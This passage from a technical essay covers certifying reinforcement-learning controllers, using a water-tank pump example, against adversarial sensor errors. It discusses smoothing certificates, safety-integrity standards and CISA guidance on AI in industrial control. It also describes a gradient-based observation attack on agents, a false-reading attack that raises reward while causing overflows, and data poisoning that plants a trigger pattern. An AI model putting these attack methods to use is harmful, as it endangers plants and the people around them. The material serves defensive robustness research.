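An ordinary digital image cannot record a change of 0.3 of a grey level, so the last figure does not rule out any real attack that changes every pixel. The ℓ2 certificate is still informative because it also covers uneven errors. A radius of 0.1 covers a change of 25 grey levels in one pixel, or of one level in each of 650 pixels.

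The √d that appears when converting the norm reflects a real weakness of adding independent noise to each reading. Suppose 50 instruments all measure the tank's level, the controller adds independent noise with a σ of 0.1 to each reading, and the policy acts on their average. The noise in the average then has a σ of only 0.1/√50, or 0.014. An attacker can move the average by one standard deviation of its noise by shifting every reading by 0.014, whereas with a single instrument the shift would have to be 0.1.

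A smoothing certificate has to allow for a network that averages its inputs, because the method uses only the network's outputs. Changing the shape of the noise does not help much, because the average of many independent noise values with a given standard deviation is close to a bell curve whatever the original shape. Certifying an ℓ∞ error of ε on d readings therefore requires noise whose standard deviation grows roughly as ε√d.

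Whether a policy can tolerate that much noise depends on how much the readings overlap. The 50 level instruments can each take seven times as much noise as a single instrument could, because the policy averages most of it away, and the certificate loses nothing. If each instrument measures something different that the policy needs, the extra noise destroys information. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels, which may be one reason the game tolerates so little noise.

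An error of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 × 84 Atari image has an ℓ2 norm of 0.33. Certifying an action against this error with 10,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 0.146, about five times the useful maximum for Pong. Linear relaxation, however, certified every action of one SA-DQN agent in Pong against the same error.

Smoothing can certify larger errors when the error is concentrated in a few pixels. An ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 covers every ℓ2 error up to 1/255, whereas smoothing with a σ of 0.03 could cover ℓ2 errors up to 17 times as large. Interval bounds or linear relaxation are the better first choice for an operator who expects small errors in all instruments at once, while smoothing is better suited to larger errors in a few of many inputs.

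### Comparison with instrument errors

A reward certificate with a total budget limits the combined error across all steps and sensors. The table shows how large the error can be, as a percentage of span, if it is the same in every reading at every second. The table assumes a σ of 0.1, a budget of 0.2, and 10,000 undisturbed runs of each length, all successful. Under these assumptions, the certified probability of success is 92%.

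| Running time | 3 sensors | 50 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1.2% | 0.28% |
| 1 hour | 0.19% | 0.047% |
| 1 day | 0.039% | 0.010% |

To compare these figures with real instruments, the operator needs a single error limit for each instrument that includes both its accuracy when new and its drift between calibrations, which data sheets often list separately. The limits assumed here, for illustration, are 0.1% of span for a level transmitter and 0.5% for flow and temperature transmitters. A real plant would use its own data sheets and calibration records.

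For the tank, with one level and two flow readings, the combined error per second has an ℓ2 norm of

√(0.001² + 0.005² + 0.005²) = 0.0071.

With σ = 0.1, a 100-second run has a certified success probability of 99.7%. The probability stays above 90% for runs of up to about 15 minutes but falls to 20% for an hour-long run. A plant with 10 level, 20 flow and 20 temperature transmitters would keep a 90% guarantee for 46 seconds.

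Most of the tank's budget goes on the flow readings, even though they have little effect on the pump. A better arrangement gives each sensor its own noise level. If sensor i has noise σᵢ and an error of up to eᵢ, dividing every reading by its own σᵢ turns the problem back into the standard one. The quantity B/σ in the theorem then becomes

√(H × the sum of (eᵢ/σᵢ)²).

If the tank's policy tolerates a σ of 0.5 on the two flow readings, the 90% guarantee lasts about four hours instead of 15 minutes. The certificate for the level reading is unchanged, but the flow errors count for less because more noise masks them.

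Instrument drift is usually slow and in one direction, whereas the certificate allows for an attacker who chooses a new error every second. A calculation that assumed slow, one-directional drift could give a longer guarantee, but policy smoothing counts a constant offset of 0.1% as a new 0.1% error at each step. According to the invariance argument in the section on long episodes, the tank's trained policy can tolerate a level error of 4.8% of span indefinitely if the flow readings are correct. This is nearly 50 times the transmitter's assumed error.

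### Fragile policies or loose bounds

Ordinary networks are fragile. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, attacks within the budget sharply reduced the rewards of undefended agents, so no improvement in certification can give those agents a large radius. It is harder to tell how far the small radii of smoothed and robustly trained policies reflect weaknesses in the policies themselves.

If an attack lowers the reward to the certified value, the certificate is exact, however crude the attack. Wu and colleagues often found this for certificates from the tree search, which they tested by attacking at every step of the episode and choosing each error with ten gradient steps. They also found policies that earned the same reward under attack but had very different certificates. In those cases, the policy with the lower certified reward either has a weakness that the attack missed or has a looser bound.

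A large gap is harder to interpret, and Kumar and colleagues caution that the one they found for smoothed agents may come from a weak attack. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker looks for actions whose Q-values at the correct reading are well below that of the best action. If the loss is too small to be worth the budget, he leaves the reading alone.
2. He uses gradient steps to find an error that would make the agent choose one of these actions, and stops as soon as it succeeds, to save budget.
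3. Among the errors he can afford, he uses the one that leads to the worst action.

Against a smoothed agent, the attacker replaces each Q-value with an average over 128 noisy copies of the observation. But the agent acts on a single noise draw that the attacker can't predict, so an error that makes the bad action look best on average may fail on that draw. Kumar and colleagues give this as one reason for the attack's poor results. The unpredictability also gives the agent real protection, so the poor results are not purely due to a flaw in the attack.

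The attack is also limited because it scores each action by the network's own Q-values, which can be wrong, and does not plan a sequence of errors in advance. The walking robots in the first section and Sun and colleagues' Freeway policy both lost far more reward to a better-designed attack than to a simpler one, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of a large true radius.

We know how the tank works, so we can estimate directly how far the certified reward falls below the true worst case. With a σ of 0.1 and a budget of 0.3, policy smoothing certifies an average reward of at least 66.7. If an attacker spreads this budget evenly over 100 seconds, he lowers each second's level reading by 0.03. The level then drifts towards 0.78, with random variation of about 0.01, and a rough calculation gives an average reward above 99. A better-timed attack would do more damage, but one second on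 the wrong pump setting changes the water level so little that the true worst case is probably much closer to 99 than to 67.

Sampling also makes the certificates looser. For action certificates, increasing the number of noisy copies from 10,000 to a million would raise the largest certifiable radius from 2.25σ to about 3.0σ. This modest gain would require a hundred times the computation and would help only policies that already choose the same action on nearly every copy.

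Some action radii are small because the choice of action matters little at that moment, not because the policy is weak or the bound is loose. Wu and colleagues attribute the low points of Pong's cycle to the times when the ball is flying away from the agent and no move is critical. The Q-values of the actions are then almost equal, so a tiny error can change which one is highest. An average of action radii over the whole game mixes these moments with the critical ones, so a policy could have a low average even if its actions are hard to change at the critical moments.

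## What a certificate promises a plant operator

A certified radius in sensor units is only one part of a guarantee for a plant. The guarantee also depends on the network, the equipment, the starting conditions and how the supplier estimated the success rate. For the tank, a complete certificate might read:

> The level will stay at or below 0.80 for 100 seconds with a probability of at least 98.2%, whatever errors an attacker adds to the readings within a total ℓ2 budget of 0.1. This guarantee assumes that network version 12 sets the pump once a second, the controller adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the level, inflow and outflow readings, the level starts at 0.76, and customers draw a steady 0.20. Simulations support the 98.2% figure with 95% confidence.

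The theorem of Kumar and colleagues applies directly to the event "no overflow", where an overflow is any level above 0.80. Suppose simulations show that at least 99.9% of runs without an attack have no overflow. Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, and an attack budget equal to σ lowers this by 1 to 2.09, which gives a probability of 98.2%. The overflow rate is therefore guaranteed to be at most 1.8% under attack, compared with at most 0.1% without one.

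### Reading the certificate clause by clause

Every clause of the certificate is a condition that an ordinary event at the plant can violate. If that happens, the tank may still be safe, but the certificate no longer shows that it is.

| Clause | Event that voids it |
|---|---|
| Network version 12 | An engineer retrains the network on last month's data |
| Fresh noise on every reading | A technician turns off the noise because the pump switches too often |
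| Errors in the three readings | An attacker sends a command straight to the pump |
| Total ℓ2 budget of 0.1 | An attacker overwrites a level reading of 0.76 with 0.50 |
| 100 seconds | The controller keeps running for an hour |
| Level starts at 0.76 | An operator restarts the controller at 0.79 |
| Steady draw of 0.20 and the simulated pump | Contractors fit a more powerful pump |
| Level at or below 0.80 | The operator lowers the limit to 0.78 |
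| 95% confidence | The supplier tested 20 networks and reported only the best result |

The noise clause implicitly assumes, as the proof does, that the attacker chooses each error before the controller draws the noise for that reading. If the level transmitter added the noise instead, an attacker who altered the signal on its way to the controller could see the noise first and cancel it. The controller therefore has to add the noise itself, after the reading arrives. It also needs a random-number generator that an attacker cannot predict, which rules out the fixed seeds that are common in simulations.

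The budget clause excludes many ordinary instrument faults as well as overwritten readings. If the level gauge freezes at 0.50 while the tank is filling, the policy keeps the pump running, mostly on low, and the level rises by about 0.0026 per second. The gauge's growing error uses up the budget of 0.1 after about 16 seconds, when the true level is only 0.54. The tank passes 0.80 about 100 seconds later, when the certificate no longer applies. Changing an instrument's span also changes the guarantee, because an error of 0.1 represents twice as much water if the span doubles.

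The clause about customers matters even without an attacker. If customers stop drawing water, turning the pump off no longer lowers the level, and every second the pump runs on low raises it by 0.004. Unless the policy changes its switching point, the noise will still make it choose low in a third to a half of its decisions. Starting from 0.76, the tank would overflow after about 30 seconds, whereas the same network without noise would keep the pump off.

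The confidence clause does not hold if the supplier runs many tests and reports only a favourable one. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure. A network whose true success rate is exactly 99.9% has a 5% chance of passing this test. If a supplier tests 20 such networks, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The supplier should choose a network first and then certify it on new runs.

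### A high reward does not rule out overflows

The reward drops by one point for each second the tank is outside its limits, so a run with a one-second overflow still scores 99 out of 100. A certified average reward of 99.2 alone does not rule out an attack that causes a one-second overflow in 80% of runs. An operator who wants to prevent overflows should therefore certify that event directly, as in the example.

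An attack can raise the reward while making the plant less safe. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study tasks with a reward to maximize and a separate cost to keep below a limit. They call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than any policy that stays within the limit, so every tempting policy exceeds the limit.

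An attacker can exploit this by choosing false readings that maximize the reward. Suppose the tank's operator also rewarded the policy for storing more water. An attacker who made the level look too low would cause the policy to store more, increasing the reward at least until the tank overflowed. An alarm for falling reward would not go off, and a certified lower bound on reward would still hold. Liu and colleagues found this attack effective at causing unsafe behaviour in their simulated control tasks.

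They also prove a limit on the total cost under a per-step bound ε. It depends on L, which limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change with the reading. For a policy that never breaks its limit without an attack, the discounted cost under attack is at most

2Lε × C × [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] × [p + γ/(1 − γ)],

where C is the largest cost of one step and p is the largest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. With C = 1, p = 1 and γ = 0.99, the cost can never exceed 100. The formula gives a lower figure only if an attack changes the action probabilities by less than about a quarter of a percentage point. It shows that smoother policies are harder to make unsafe, but it is too loose to certify the tank.

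### From the simulator to the plant

The 99.9% success rate comes from simulated runs, so the certificate applies to the simulator. The theorem holds for every plant, so to carry the certificate over to the real tank, the operator only needs to show that the success rate without an attack is as high there as in the simulator. The operator doesn't have to attack the real tank or check how well the simulator predicts the effects of an attack. This is an advantage over certificates from trajectory trees and reachable sets, which need a model that is accurate in every state an attacker could drive the plant into.

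Small differences still matter. If the real tank overflowed in an extra 1% of undisturbed runs, its success rate would be 98.9%, and the guaranteed maximum failure rate for a budget of σ would rise from 1.8% to nearly 10%.

The table shows how the guarantee at 95% confidence depends on the number of runs without a failure. The runs can take place in the simulator or at the plant.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate without an attack | Failure rate for B = 0.5σ | For B = σ | For B = 2σ |
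|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.3% | 19% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 23% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.48% | 1.8% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.17% | 0.75% | 7.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 0.0028% | 0.021% | 0.58% |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the third row from 2,995 to about 4,700.

An operator could collect this evidence on the tank itself. The 2,995 runs of 100 seconds would take about 83 hours, plus the time to return the level to 0.76 before each run. A separate overfill switch would have to stay active during the tests, and any run in which it stopped the pump would count as a failure. For a heating controller with one-day episodes, the same test would take more than eight years, so the supplier would have to rely mostly on a simulator.

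More test runs can lower the guaranteed failure rate only as far as the policy's actual reliability allows. With a σ of 0.1, the noise alone makes the tank overflow in about one run in 18,000, or about once every three weeks. So for an error budget of σ, no amount of testing could bring the guaranteed failure rate below about 0.2%.

### Failure targets in industrial safety standards

Industrial plants already have numerical targets for dangerous failures. The main general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industry. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, explains how to set these targets on behalf of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would occur without protection, decide how often they can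 tolerate it, and assign the required reduction to one or more protective systems.

Some protective systems act only on demand, such as a *trip*, which closes a valve or stops a pump when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Others have to work continuously. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate targets for the two kinds of system.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation |
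|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The certificate's 1.8% applies to each 100-second run, and the policy controls the tank all the time, so the figure should not be read as a SIL 1 figure for a trip, although it looks like one. If each of the 36 runs in an hour started from the same state and an attacker used the whole budget every time, the certificate would allow an average of 0.66 overflows per hour.

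According to Brown, IEC 61508 does not let an operator claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour (about one in 11 years) for an ordinary control system unless the system's design follows the standard. Proving even that rate for the tank under attack would require a failure rate without an attack of about one in a billion runs. Showing this by simulation would take about 3 billion runs without a failure, equivalent to 10,000 years of operation.

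The standard's targets describe how often a system fails, whereas the certificate limits the chance of failure if an attack of a given size occurs. Converting one into the other requires the frequency of attacks, which nobody can estimate as reliably as the failure rate of a valve. Ordinary instrument errors, by contrast, are always present and use up part of the same error budget.

The noise can make the rest of the safety system harder to build. Suppose an operator tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years. If an ordinary controller lets the level reach the limit once in 11 years, the trip may fail in at most 0.11% of demands, which is a SIL 2 target. The noise-injected policy would need the trip about 17 times a year even without an attack. Brown explains that a safety function with more than one demand per year is subject to targets for dangerous failures per hour. The trip would then be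 allowed only about 10⁻⁸ such failures per hour, which is a SIL 3 target. Less noise would reduce demands on the trip, but also the size of the observation error that the certificate covers.

Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says that IEC 61511 sets the same floor of 10⁻⁵ per hour and lets an operator count the control system as reducing a risk by a factor of at most 10. A better robustness certificate would not by itself raise this limit. Kenexis also says that the standard has covered deliberate attacks since 2016. A certificate could help an operator assess the risk of such attacks by showing how large a false reading the controller can withstand.

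### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

Official advice emphasizes fallback systems more than the controller's own reliability. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning in general, including reinforcement learning.

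CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before an operator notices them. No person could approve a pump setting every second, and with the pump on high, the tank level rises from 0.76 to above 0.80 in seven seconds. Under this advice, a learned policy would be better suited to recommending a target level every few hours, with a conventional controller running the pump.

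The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for when to do so. They warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current international technical standards for AI mostly concern ordinary computer systems.

CISA recommends testing on simple systems first and then on more realistic ones, including *hardware in the loop*, where real control equipment runs against a simulated process. Such a test could reveal delays or rounding errors that a pure simulation misses, but not a wrong assumption about the pump or the customers, because those would still be simulated.

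CISA advises operators to keep updating AI models with new data from the plant, but every update voids the certificate. Recertifying a small network by repeating several thousand simulated runs may take less than an hour, so the supplier can make certification part of each update. Repeating tests at the plant would take far longer.

CISA also tells operators to plan for false inputs and for *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Poisoned data could teach a network to behave dangerously whenever a particular pattern appears in its readings. Because the theorem makes no assumption about the network, policy smoothing limits the damage from such a pattern, but only if the pattern fits within the budget.

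### Evidence from plants

The main tests of reward certificates used games and other simulated tasks. Li and colleagues' machine-maintenance problem is the closest to an industrial plant. Wear runs from 0 to 10, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, or 5% of the range. This is a textbook model with one measurement and two actions, so the results provide little evidence about a plant with dozens of interacting instruments.

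In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. Process Engineering's *Safety of tank storage facilities* reports that the level gauge showed no change for three hours while a pipeline filled the tank. No attacker or neural network was involved, but a frozen gauge is an observation perturbation in the sense used here, and after three hours its error would exceed almost any certified budget.

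The official response concentrated on independent protection. Investigators wanted automatic overfill systems that could stop the supply and were separate from the tank's gauges, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* describes a further recommendation that the industry agree on a common method for deciding how reliable these systems must be. Independence alone is not enough, since the Buncefield tank already had a separate high-level switch, which failed.

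### The case for certificates

A certificate holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Li and colleagues say its purpose is to end the repeated game between attackers and defenders. Several policies that withstood one attack later failed against a better one, and an operator who installs a controller for ten years cannot keep testing it against every new attack.

Certificates can also help to compare policies, some more than others. For a given σ and budget, the policy-smoothing theorem always ranks policies by their success rate without an attack, so an operator could get the same ranking just by testing them with noise. Action certificates and trajectory searches provide more information, because they can give very different results for two policies that perform equally well without an attack.

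Action certificates also show where a policy is fragile, which can suggest a simple fix. In the maintenance problem, the best policy repairs the machine once its wear reaches a threshold. Li and colleagues explain that risk-averse training lowers this threshold, so the policy is more likely to order a necessary repair even when the reading is wrong. The tank's operator could similarly lower the switch-off point from 0.75 to 0.70. Without added noise, the largest level error that the tank can tolerate indefinitely would then rise from 0.048 to 0.098, but the tank would store less water.

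The most practical use of a certificate may be to set a requirement for the sensors. Suppose the tank has a second level gauge that is accurate to 0.001 and out of an attacker's reach. If an alarm stops the pump whenever the two gauges differ by more than 0.046, the error in the first gauge can't exceed 0.047 without setting off the alarm. That is within the 0.048 the original policy can tolerate. The operator then enforces the error bound instead of assuming it. This certificate also relies on the tank's known behaviour and on correct flow readings, so the operator would need to check those too.

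### The case for limits and trips

Once a plant has an independent level gauge, a trip can prevent the overflow directly. Suppose a float switch at 0.78 stops the pump within two seconds. The level would then rise only to 0.796, even with the pump on full power and no customers drawing water. The trip works for any network and for false readings of any size, and retraining the network does not affect it. A SIL 2 trip fails in at most 1% of demands. For preventing overflows, the switch is clearly a better investment than a certificate, and the operator should fit it first.

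A trip helps less with hazards that have no simple safe state. Stopping the pump prevents an overflow, but the usual draw would then lower the tank from 0.78 to the lower limit of 0.20 in less than five minutes. A second switch could restart the pump, but in a plant with many connected processes, shutting down one part may endanger another. An attacker could also waste energy or wear out the pump while keeping the level between the limits. This would not trigger a trip, but a reward certificate could restrict it.

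The two kinds of protection can work together. If an attack has at most a 1.8% chance of pushing the level past its limit and the trip fails 1% of the time, the chance of an overflow is at most about 1 in 5,500. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so an attacker who can falsify the policy's readings must have no way to disable the trip.

For a plant like the tank, a certificate is therefore most useful as evidence about how well the controller performs and how accurate its sensors must be, but it can't replace the trip. Where the plant's equations are known, a certificate based on them is better than policy smoothing, because it can cover unlimited running time and doesn't require noise that disturbs the plant.

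### Questions for a supplier

1. Which network, software version and noise level does the certificate cover, and who repeats the certification after an update?
2. Does the controller add the noise after the readings arrive, and could an attacker predict it?
3. How wrong can every instrument be at once, in its own units, and for how long?
4. What detects a frozen, missing or overwritten reading, and what does the controller do then?
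5. Which starting states, levels of demand and equipment settings does the certificate cover?
6. Does it limit the average reward or the probability of the accident we want to prevent?
7. How many runs support it, how many failed, and did you choose the network using the same runs?
8. How many undisturbed runs have you completed on a real plant, and how did the failure rate compare with the simulator's?
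9. How often will the controller set off our trips when nobody is attacking it?
10. Can we switch it off at any time and return to conventional control?
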